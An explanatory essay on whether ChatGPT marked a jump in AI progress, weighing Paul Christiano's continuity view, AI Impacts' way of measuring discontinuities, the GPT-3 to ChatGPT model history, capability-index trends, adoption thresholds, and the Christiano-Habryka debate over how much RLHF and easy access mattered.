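# How the continuity view of AI progress explains ChatGPT

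## What the continuity view says and how a jump is measured

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone could type a question in ordinary language on a web page and get a fluent answer, and within weeks the program was famous around the world. For many users, it was their first encounter with a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3, an earlier model in the same family, since 2020.

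The continuity view holds that AI will improve without jumps that are large compared with past trends, so weaker systems will have large effects before the strongest ones exist. Its best-known defender is Paul Christiano, a researcher who used to work on safety at OpenAI. On this view, ChatGPT was a product that won over the public while its underlying models kept improving at about their usual pace. Christiano's fullest known statement about ChatGPT is a set of comments on the forum LessWrong in January 2023, based on a theory that predates them.

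Several people close to the technology thought at the time that little had changed. John Schulman, who led the team that developed ChatGPT, told Manke, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley, that the models had improved gradually and that the public's enthusiasm surprised him. Thirty or forty friends and relatives had tried the chat model before its release and liked it, but nobody raved. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the investment firm a16z that ChatGPT was "fundamentally the same technology" as the models developers could already use. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the technology "not particularly innovative" (Carpenter, 2023). The researcher Dallas Card wrote in *ChatGPT Dominance* that researchers had already been through most of this shock when GPT-3 came out, or even earlier.

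I wouldn't lean on this testimony too hard.

OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model, before it released ChatGPT, and Schulman said this was why people inside the company weren't excited. Staff were comparing ChatGPT with its successor, so their reaction is weak evidence of how much better it was than GPT-3. LeCun worked for a competitor and was talking about techniques, and familiar techniques can still produce a much better model.

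### From language model to chatbot

Developers make a language model in stages. In pre-training, they run it over a huge amount of text and adjust its internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next word. Most of the model's knowledge and skill comes from this stage. But a pre-trained model only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as an exam paper would. In supervised fine-tuning, people write examples of good answers and developers train the model further on them, which partly corrects this.

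Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments instead of their writing. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people compare several sample answers and their preferences become a training signal. Developers usually train a second model to predict the human ratings, then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. According to Schulman, the earliest recognisable version of the method appeared in a paper with Christiano as first author, which dealt with Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI's safety team later applied the idea to summarising text. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI was already tuning models on human feedback before ChatGPT.

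OpenAI offered GPT-3, and later the GPT-3.5 series of 2022, through an API (application programming interface), which lets a developer's software send text to OpenAI's servers and get text back. This suits people who are building products. Other people encounter the model only if someone builds a product they want, so a model can be on sale for years while most of the public has never seen it used.

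### Christiano's argument

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. This is a much larger subject than chatbots. The essay calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is a little under 3 percent growth a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. The test is whether output completes a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling begins. If the two periods could overlap, almost any takeoff would pass, because four years of growth that include a one-year doubling at least double output.

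In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for past failures of this kind of test. It searched estimates of world output for any doubling in *n* years that did not follow a doubling in 4*n* years. It found one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of farming. The data for those millennia are very rough, but the arrival of farming is one of the few changes in history comparable to what people expect from advanced AI, so the precedents don't all favour Christiano.

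The term "slow takeoff" can mislead here. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used it for a process lasting decades or centuries, but Christiano's version takes a few years. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, remarked that this is much faster than any mainstream view. Christiano expects AI powerful enough for perhaps 50 percent growth a year to come some years before AI that can double the economy in one year. AI would therefore have larger effects sooner than if little happened until the strongest system appeared. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

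The core argument for the continuity view is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because it is easier to work out how. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, producing economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the better one could. The incredibly intelligent AI would then arrive in a world that its predecessors had changed beyond recognition.

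Few people would deny that excellent machines have inferior predecessors, but the claim about effects is contentious because being nearly good enough is sometimes worth nothing. For example, a bridge that reaches 95 percent of the way across a river carries no traffic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prominent advocate of a fast takeoff, attacked the essay on this point in a 2021 exchange with Christiano.

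Humans and chimpanzees look like a case of this kind. Their lineages separated about seven million years ago, a short time by evolutionary standards, and only one of them built nuclear reactors. If AI followed the same pattern, a slight improvement past some threshold would turn an almost useless system into one that would take over the world.

Christiano replies that natural selection was not favouring chimpanzees that were good at technology, science or passing on culture. Easy improvements in those abilities could therefore go unmade for a very long time, and they came quickly once selection began to reward them. Change is continuous in the trait under selection but can be abrupt in others, just as features of a technology that nobody is trying to improve often change rapidly. AI developers will be trying to make AI useful, so usefulness should rise fairly smoothly. Alexander compares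 the chimpanzee's situation to a company that has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales soar when it opens one, but few firms that care about profit would go without one for long.

Ngo was only partly persuaded by the reply, which depends on two claims. He put 50 percent on the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30 percent on the claim that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to their AIs. Whole fields do overlook things, as when AI researchers dismissed neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert critiqued them in the book *Perceptrons*. Developers also train on a task that is easy to measure, rather than optimising directly for usefulness, and hope that useful skills follow, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

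That last objection matters for ChatGPT because predicting the next word is not the same as being helpful to users. If developers had put little work into helpfulness, Christiano's rule allows it to improve abruptly while the underlying models improve smoothly. This makes the continuity view easier to defend but harder to test. A defender can answer any observed jump by saying that developers weren't optimising for that quantity, so a fair test has to name the quantity in advance.

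### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts also worked out a way to put a size on jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated substantially in 2020, defines a discontinuity by how many years early some progress arrived. The calculation, which AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out in detail, amounts to this:

*size of the jump in years = (new value − value the past trend predicted for that date) ÷ past progress per year*

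Suppose the best translation program scored 40 points in 2010 and 60 in 2015 on a test with no maximum score, a gain of 4 points a year. At that rate, the best score in 2017 would be 68. If a new program scores 100 that year, it is 32 points above the trend, a jump equal to eight years of progress at the past rate. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred, so this one would be neither, even though the score rose by two thirds in two years. A large jump in 2017 would have required a score of at least 468.

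When a trend is exponential, the same calculation works with doublings instead of points. The size of a ten-year jump then depends heavily on how fast the field was already moving. A ten-year jump is about 15 percent above trend if the quantity doubles every fifty years, but about a thousand times the trend value if it doubles every year. In a field as fast as AI, a system could astonish everybody and still be a jump of only a year or two.

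Choosing the trend takes judgment too. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. It was 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which also fits the earlier data. AI Impacts therefore reserves the word "robust" for jumps that a researcher judged to be clear departures from a well-established trend.

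*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 trends, though the project's own page counts 38. Ten events produced robust jumps equal to more than a century of earlier progress, including the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missiles. Five more produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the trends were too unclear for the departures to be remarkable.

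About a third of the trends contained at least one large robust jump. That share is at best a loose upper limit for technologies in general, because AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped and looked for data on the promising ones. It therefore isn't a base rate for estimating the chance that AI will have a large jump. Grace came away thinking that large jumps are more common than she had believed, though still not that common.

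Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a jump of ten years or more. Chess programs improved so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of its trend, but that trend was only two years long. Jumps in language models are similarly hard to measure because OpenAI's GPT series began only in 2018, which leaves little earlier data to extrapolate from.

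### Capability, adoption and economic effect

Some of Grace's cases show how steady progress in one quantity can produce a leap in another. Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919. Aeroplanes had gradually been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they could not set a record for the crossing until they could fly roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so, their average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner. AI Impacts puts the jump in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean at 351 years.

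Penicillin is a closer parallel to a chatbot. Grace found no jump in the trend of American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived, and it does not seem to have been much more effective than the previous drug among patients who took them. But it was far less unpleasant to take, which makes treatment more likely.

It helps to distinguish capability, adoption and economic effect in AI. Capability is what a model can do when well prompted. Adoption is how many people use a system, and how much. Economic effect is how that use changes output, which Christiano's doubling test measures. Each can change without the others. GPT-3 could write passable essays in 2020, when most people had never heard of it, and millions of people can chat with a program without visibly changing world output.

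Much of the argument over ChatGPT confuses adoption with capability. Someone who calls it a sudden break usually means adoption, while someone who replies that the models had been improving for years means capability, and both can be right. Adoption still matters to the continuity view, because Christiano's argument requires weaker AI to have large effects, which it can't have until people use it. If capable models can go largely unnoticed for two years and then spread within weeks, smooth progress in capability does not guarantee a smooth change in the world.

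## How much the models improved from GPT-3 to ChatGPT

If ChatGPT was mainly a new product, the models behind it should have improved at about their usual pace between 2020 and the end of 2022. They improved a great deal in that time, but the biggest change seems to have come in the spring of 2022, with a model that few people outside the field heard of. The improvement from that model to ChatGPT was smaller.

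### The releases in order

GPT-3 went on sale in mid-2020 under the name davinci. It had 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and OpenAI had trained it only to continue text. *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023) reconstructs the history of the GPT-3 model family from OpenAI's documents and outside tests. According to the paper, the first model could already write fluently, recall many facts, and learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt (in-context learning). The dates below for the spring 2022 releases are approximate.

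| Model | Release | Training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | Mid-2020 | Pre-training on text |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) | January 2022 | Supervised fine-tuning of GPT-3 on instructions |
| code-davinci-002 | Spring 2022 | Training on text and code, probably followed by tuning on instructions |
| text-davinci-002 | Spring 2022 | Supervised fine-tuning of code-davinci-002 on human-written answers and on model answers that raters had picked out |
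| text-davinci-003 | November 2022, days before ChatGPT | RLHF |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | RLHF, with conversations added |

People at OpenAI also use the name InstructGPT for later models tuned from GPT-3.5, which is one reason accounts of the sequence disagree.

OpenAI presented code-davinci-002 as a tool for programmers, but it was probably also the most capable GPT-3.5 model for ordinary language. It probably didn't start from the original GPT-3. Its training data ran to 2021, while GPT-3's stopped in 2019, and it could take in about four times as much text at once, which is hard to add to a finished model. It could also solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, which the original GPT-3 couldn't do and text-davinci-001 did badly. *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* suggests that this ability came from training on code, but notes that the evidence is only a correlation.

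OpenAI didn't publish the name GPT-3.5 at first, so developers who used text-davinci-002 couldn't know they had moved off GPT-3. If capability jumped anywhere between 2020 and the end of 2022, it was most likely in that move. A jump there would fit the claim that ChatGPT itself was a modest step, but it would give less support to the claim that all progress before ChatGPT was smooth.

ChatGPT began as a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. According to OpenAI's launch post, human trainers then wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI mixed these with its InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue, and then ran several rounds of RLHF using trainers' rankings of alternative replies from the chatbot.

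The launch post compares how InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT accepted the premise and described how excited he was. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then described what he might have thought of the country. OpenAI chose this example, so it may not be representative.

### What tuning added

Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect of tuning in the InstructGPT paper (2022). They took prompts of the kind that customers sent to the API, generated answers with several models and asked hired raters which they preferred. Raters preferred the tuned 175-billion-parameter model to plain GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time, and to GPT-3 prompted with worked examples about 71 percent of the time. Raters even preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred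 times larger.

The small model almost certainly knew much less than GPT-3, since knowledge tends to grow with size, but raters preferred it because it did what they asked. This is the clearest evidence that usefulness can rise sharply while capability stays the same or even falls, and OpenAI had it months before ChatGPT. The drop from 85 to 71 percent also shows that careful prompting recovers some, but by no means all, of the benefit of tuning.

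*How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* goes further and argues that tuning unlocks skills a model already has. Its main reason is that tuning is so small compared with pre-training. OpenAI reported about 77,000 instruction examples, against some 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in GPT-3's pre-training. Google's instruction tuning of its PaLM model took 0.4 percent as much computing as the pre-training. A model is unlikely to learn much chemistry from so little material, but it could learn to answer the question it is asked. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because nobody has shown that a small dataset can't teach a model anything new.

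Tuning also made the models worse in some ways. text-davinci-002 was better than code-davinci-002 at answering questions without examples, but worse at learning from examples. text-davinci-003 regained some of that ability, but ChatGPT seems to have lost nearly all of it in exchange for keeping track of a conversation. So a researcher who tested the models with worked examples could have concluded that OpenAI's products were getting worse during 2022.

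Shared benchmarks show a similar pattern. Stanford's HELM project tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects where random guessing scores 25 percent. The original davinci scored about 42 percent, and text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both scored about 57. The first version of gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model that OpenAI put on the API in March 2023, scored about 59. Nearly all of the gain came before text-davinci-003. Researchers also tested six models, from davinci to gpt-3.5-turbo, on nine kinds of language-understanding task. They found that performance did not improve steadily from one release to the next, and that RLHF made the models worse at some tasks.

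OpenAI's staff described the step to ChatGPT in much the same way. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), published by MIT Technology Review, Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw capability between the models, but that ChatGPT was easier to use and better at inferring what people wanted. Leike said, "It's not a fundamentally more capable model than what we had previously." He added that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year, although the release dates suggest about eight months.

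These statements are narrower than they can seem when quoted alone. Schulman was talking about standard benchmarks, which mostly score single answers and so measure little of how well a model holds a conversation. Leike called the improvement in doing what people want "amazing progress". Liam Fedus, another OpenAI scientist who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that adding conversational data had a big positive effect. In OpenAI's limited tests before launch, the model also seemed a bit more factual than its predecessors.

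Users disagreed about whether the model itself had improved. One had tried to get GPT-3 to hold a conversation and found its replies superficial and often incoherent. After seeing ChatGPT, this user concluded that GPT-3 had been stronger all along and that the prompts had been at fault. Another was convinced that the model had improved, because text-davinci-002 answered questions about causes with nonsense about half the time, while ChatGPT handled them well. One such question was whether a window that shattered when Pete and Steve both threw rocks at it would have shattered if Pete hadn't thrown his.

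A later check made this less clear. Someone gave text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo two of these puzzles. All three solved the window puzzle and failed a harder one, in which a slow policeman slips on spilled oil while chasing a fast thief. This is weak evidence because there were only two attempts per question, and gpt-3.5-turbo was not identical to the first ChatGPT. A user's trivia test found text-davinci-003 only slightly better than text-davinci-002, and Christiano also judged the difference between those two models to be modest.

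The evidence suggests that ChatGPT was a small step in capability, meaning what a model can do when prompted well. But most people don't prompt well, so the results they could get from the model may have improved much more than the benchmark scores did.

### The longer trend

The evaluation group METR measures models by time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and that GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The first increase is about 5.2 doublings over the 33 months from mid-2020 to March 2023, or one every 6.4 months. The second is about 4.6 doublings over the 29 months to August 2025, or one every 6.2 months.

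The two rates are very close, and Epoch considers both gains consistent with the longer trend. But ChatGPT was released during the first period, and the average rate for that period doesn't show whether progress was steady. The average would be the same if models had made no progress for 32 months and then improved 36-fold in the final month.

A finer test needs more models and a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides one by combining many benchmarks, most of which are useful only for a few years before models score close to full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

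*score = σ(α(C − D))*

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Fitting the formula to many models and benchmarks together makes it possible to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models connect the benchmarks they were tested on.

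Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of pace in this index and three other measures: METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a machine-learning coding test. Epoch tried eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to only the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the later results, mainly over the following six months.

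Progress had clearly sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Across the measures that showed a speed-up, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which began to appear in September 2024 and work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast. The acceleration may be narrower than it looks, because these measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore train models directly on such problems.

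The date of the break is less certain than the break itself. Ho and colleagues found that the pace nearly doubled in spring 2024, some months before the first reasoning models. Their detector also falsely detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that had none.

None of this evidence can show whether capabilities jumped with ChatGPT. Detecting a jump in November 2022 would require a trend leading up to it, and Epoch's index series has only one score from before then, a GPT-3.5 score dated March 2022.

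The index does show that GPT-4 was unusual. In Epoch AI's data it scores 126, against 113 for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, though the uncertainty ranges are wide, roughly 121 to 130 and 105 to 118. GPT-4 then led the index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, while the next-longest lead lasted just over three months. GPT-4 is therefore a better candidate for a jump than ChatGPT. But it came out in March 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, so it can't explain the public's response in December 2022.

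### How weak a claim "no discontinuity" is

Epoch AI estimates progress among models without reasoning at about 6 points a year on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). AI Impacts counts a jump as a moderate discontinuity if it equals ten years of progress, which is 60 points at that rate. That is three times the 20-point gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024 that scores 130, and GPT-5, a model from August 2025 that scores 150.

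Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162, about 36 points more than GPT-4, or six years of progress at the old rate. If OpenAI had released a model that good in March 2023 instead of GPT-4, almost everybody would have called it a sudden break, but it would still have fallen short of AI Impacts' threshold. The gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 is about two years of progress. When reasoning models arrived, Epoch's fitted line for them was just under five points above the line for other models, or about nine months of progress.

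The rate of 6 points a year comes from models released after ChatGPT, so applying it to 2022 is a guess. Even if that rate is somewhat off, we still learn very little from the absence of a ten-year jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that jumps of this size are rare across technologies, so few people should have expected one from a chatbot. The continuity claim would be more useful if it specified how many months ahead of trend ChatGPT was, but we can't work that out from the existing data.

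Critics of trendlines object, more fundamentally, that a smooth line hides the inventions that sustain it. In their view, each method yields quick gains and then runs out, so progress stays steady only if someone finds the next method in time. OpenAI used larger models, training on code, instruction tuning and RLHF to get from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, and the trend did not guarantee any of these.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* defends extrapolation when the causes of a trend are poorly understood. A good engineer could work out that a ramjet has a top speed of around 3,500 kilometres an hour, and so predict where one run of airspeed records would end. Nobody can do that calculation for AI, because nobody knows why larger models keep improving or when the improvement will stop. Without such knowledge, it is a sensible default to assume that a trend will last a while longer.

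That is a fair defence of forecasting from trends, but reasoning models show its limits. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. The new method steepened the trend, and nobody could have predicted that from the earlier trend alone. This limit matters less for ChatGPT, because the claim there is about the size of a past improvement, whatever caused it.

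The scale itself is a bigger problem. The index has no natural zero or unit, so we could add 50 points to every score, or double them all, and a jump measured in years would stay the same size. But stretching one part of the scale more than another would change the jump's size, and nothing in the benchmarks rules out such a stretch.

The size of a jump in time horizon can depend heavily on the scale used to measure it. If GPT-3's time horizon is set to 1, GPT-4's is 36 and GPT-5's is 900. The gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 13 units a year, and a straight line at that rate stays below 70 in August 2025, when GPT-5 was released. On this scale, GPT-5 was a jump of about 65 years ahead of the trend. Measured in doublings, the jump was less than a month. Doublings are the more sensible scale here because they give nearly the same rate of progress in both periods, but this means choosing the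 scale because progress looks smooth on it. The ECI gives some independent support for using doublings, since its scores track the logarithm of time horizon fairly closely.

Critics add that people care about whether a model can do arithmetic, write a working program or break into a computer, not about points on an index, and that such skills can appear quickly while the average rises slowly. GPT-3 was perhaps one or two years ahead of trend at predicting text, but it could already do some arithmetic, which smaller models could hardly do at all. Defenders of the continuity view answer that anyone who expects jumps should name a measurable skill beforehand and bet on it. That is reasonable but hard to do, because the skills that turn out to matter are often obvious only afterwards. ChatGPT's most plausible jump was in how well it served people who had never written a prompt, which none of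 the measures here tracks.

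## Why a modest model change drew so many users

ChatGPT gained its first million users in five days, according to a Korean news report, 문 (2026), *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated from web-traffic data that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. About 13 million people visited it on an average day that month, more than double the December figure. The analysts couldn't recall a faster start by any consumer internet app in 20 years.

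Later growth was much slower. ChatGPT passed 100 million weekly users within about a year of launch, 200 million in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025, 문 reports, and got there the following July. The latest figure, from December 2026, is about 1.2 billion. Faisal (2026) calculates in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that roughly one in twelve of these users pays.

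ChatGPT grew from one million to a hundred million users in about eight weeks, doubling roughly every nine days. The twelvefold rise since late 2023 took three years, or about ten months per doubling. The comparison is rough because the figures mix sign-ups, monthly users and weekly users, but the difference is still huge. During those first eight weeks, people were finding out about a model that already existed, and OpenAI didn't release a much stronger one.

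### Christiano's explanation

Christiano made his January 2023 comments beneath an essay defending his own work on RLHF at OpenAI. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and so deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. If Habryka was right, Christiano's safety research had helped set off a commercial race. Christiano therefore had a personal stake in disagreeing, but Habryka wasn't neutral either, since he had been arguing his side for two years.

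Christiano had seen only a modest gain from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, the one trained with RLHF, and thought other factors mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to end users as an assistant, while it meant its API models for developers. ChatGPT was also much easier to access. People hadn't appreciated the progress since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, so ChatGPT went viral once the assistant training and easy access let them see for themselves. If there were also large differences in capability, Christiano expected them to come mostly from improvements other than RLHF.

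Habryka had guessed that OpenAI made no major upgrades between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano corrected him, saying that capabilities had increased significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on top of the earlier InstructGPT training. A developer who had used the API most days for a year agreed that the big change came between those two models.

Given this concession, RLHF deserves less credit, but so does the product. Someone who had last tried a language model in 2020 saw more than two years of progress at once, and part of their amazement was a reaction to a better model. Training a model as an assistant also changes the model itself, so it isn't packaging in the way a web page is.

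Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, gives more weight to the packaging. In *Scale, schlep, and systems* (2023), which the journalist Kelsey Piper co-drafted for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes two sources of progress, scale and schlep. Scale means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Schlep is the tedious work of turning a model into something people can use, such as prompting it well, tuning it for a task, connecting it to a search engine and building an interface. Cotra compares a language model to an engine and a product like ChatGPT to a car.

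Before ChatGPT, anyone who made an account could try InstructGPT in OpenAI's "playground", a web page with controls such as "temperature" and "frequency penalty". Experts found these settings useful, but they intimidated everyone else, and ChatGPT hid them. Cotra calls the difference between the two products essentially one of presentation, user experience and marketing.

That goes a bit too far, since OpenAI had also added conversations to the training data. Cotra considers scale, rather than packaging, by far the biggest factor in how much language models have improved, and she expects schlep to help more on better models. Asking a model to reason step by step, for example, helps only if the model is large enough.

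### Better quality or a lower threshold

Steady progress can produce a sudden crowd in two quite different ways, and an invented example separates them. Suppose each potential user starts using a chatbot once its quality passes some personal threshold. The thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 65 and a standard deviation of 5. The share of people who use it is then

*share = Φ((quality − average threshold) ÷ 5)*

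where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

| Case | Quality | Average threshold | Share who use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50 | 65 | 0.1% |
| Second model | 60 | 65 | 16% |
| Third model | 70 | 65 | 84% |
| Second model, slightly improved | 61 | 65 | 21% |
| Second model, easier access | 60 | 56 | 79% |
| Both changes together | 61 | 56 | 84% |
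| First model, easier access | 50 | 56 | 12% |

In the first three rows, quality rises in equal steps of 10, while adoption goes from almost nobody to most people. Adoption rises this sharply because the models move through the range where most people's thresholds lie, even though the pace of progress stays the same.

In the next three rows, quality barely changes. A small improvement alone raises adoption from 16 to 21 percent. If the company instead makes the product free and easy to try on a simple web page, people will accept a weaker model. Lowering the average threshold by 9 points raises adoption to 79 percent with no improvement in the model.

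Christiano relies on this second explanation. Two of his main causes, assistant training and easy access, reduce the skill and effort a user needs. His point about unnoticed progress adds a factor missing from the table, since people can't use a product they have never heard of. If 84 percent of people would use a chatbot but only one in a hundred knows about it, fewer than 1 percent will use it. Publicity can then multiply the number of users by a hundred without any change in quality or thresholds.

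The last row shows that the model still matters, since the same easy access would have drawn only 12 percent of people to the first model. Similarly, Christiano thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

If access mattered more than quality, OpenAI could have had ChatGPT's success about eight months earlier by putting text-davinci-002 on a free chat page in the spring of 2022. If quality mattered more, few people would have been interested. Nobody ran that experiment, but OpenAI came close to running a different one in November 2022, when it released text-davinci-003 on the API and ChatGPT on a public web page within days of each other. Both models came from the GPT-3.5 series and had RLHF, yet only ChatGPT became famous. This is good evidence that access mattered a great deal, though it doesn't show whether ChatGPT would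 have done as well without RLHF, because both models had it.

### The overhang argument

Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact to a big gap between what people believed language models could do and what they could actually do. He thought this gap, called an overhang, would have closed eventually, probably by the time GPT-4 came out.

In his essay, Christiano uses the same idea to argue against holding back useful techniques. Suppose models gain 10 points of capability a year, and the public notices only when a usable product appears. If a new product comes out every year, people see a 10-point jump each time. If developers hold products back for three years, people see a 30-point jump, and investors, rivals and governments have to make all their adjustments at once. Christiano therefore argues that avoiding RLHF would slow progress at first but make later change faster and more abrupt.

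He applied this to spending as well. If companies hold back from building larger models now, they can scale up faster later because they start from a lower level. He would rather the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, presumably because a company already spending heavily can't suddenly spend ten times more. He also expects most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers can study systems close enough to dangerous ones, so extra time early on is less useful than extra time later. He concluded that these effects cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of slowing down.

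The claim about GPT-4 is slightly in tension with the rest of his explanation. If the public overlooked GPT-3.5 because OpenAI offered it mainly to developers, it could have overlooked GPT-4 for the same reason unless someone put it into a chat window. Microsoft was already trying to do that. According to The Wall Street Journal, the company was still working OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, when OpenAI gave it a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT, and some employees worried that ChatGPT would overshadow Bing. So a mass-market chatbot in 2023 was likely even without ChatGPT, though Microsoft might well have taken longer without a competitor.

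An overhang also formed here without anyone trying to create one. OpenAI had been selling these models all along, and neither it nor its customers had built the obvious product. Habryka recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano had doubted RLHF would matter much commercially, because otherwise more people focused on capabilities would have been working on it. If Habryka's memory is right, ChatGPT counts against that kind of reasoning, whether what had been missing was RLHF or a text box.

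### How much the release sped things up

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Christiano found this totally unreasonable. He argued that too many other factors deserved credit for the same effect, including the invention of the transformer (the design behind modern language models), the release of GPT-3, Microsoft's willingness to invest and Google's early decision not to scale up aggressively. If each got that much credit, the total would far exceed the effect being explained.

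Habryka then estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and guessed that it could vary by about 50 percent depending on market conditions and which products took off. He attributed half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, to products. The $10 billion was therefore 8 to 20 percent of the variation he attributed to products, which seemed fair for by far the biggest AI product in years.

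Much of the disagreement disappeared at this point. Christiano hadn't realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, and was probably happy to accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent. He also corrected his own argument about credit. Independent causes add up in variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, so their effects can add up to more than the total. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, there is room for a hundred independent causes worth $10 billion each:

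*100 × (10 billion)² = (100 billion)²*

Another commenter doubted the totals. A company that put $50 billion into AI in one year, paid salaries of $300,000 and spent two dollars on equipment for each dollar of salary would need about 55,000 new people. Such companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people in total. The commenter guessed that the big companies would together invest about $50 billion, in which case $10 billion would be a fifth of their spending and the claim would again be bold.

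Both men also estimated the effect in time. Christiano's overall estimate was that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, advanced AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later. Habryka said 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted was aimed more directly at advanced AI than most investment is, so he weighted each dollar three to five times as heavily. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. Neither range comes from a model that anyone could check, and even Habryka's is short. He was at least as worried about the number of companies now competing, because he expected AI regulation to be much harder to pass with Google and Microsoft both fully committed.

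### Whether RLHF made ChatGPT possible

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only by supervised learning on good dialogues. Habryka disagreed and called this the likely crux. He argued that writing good training conversations by hand would have been much more painful and would have given OpenAI less control over what the model refused to say. He saw offensive or controversial output as the main reason earlier chatbots had failed.

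Cotra sided with Christiano in the same discussion. She guessed that a chatbot built from imitation and clever prompting would have seemed about as cool as ChatGPT to a random journalist or investor. Someone else mentioned Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, which had impressed people. It seemed to rely on prompting and on tuning with role-play dialogue, though it may have used RLHF too. Schulman later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning could have come close to ChatGPT. He was in a good position to judge, but a model that only came close might not have been good enough for a product open to everybody.

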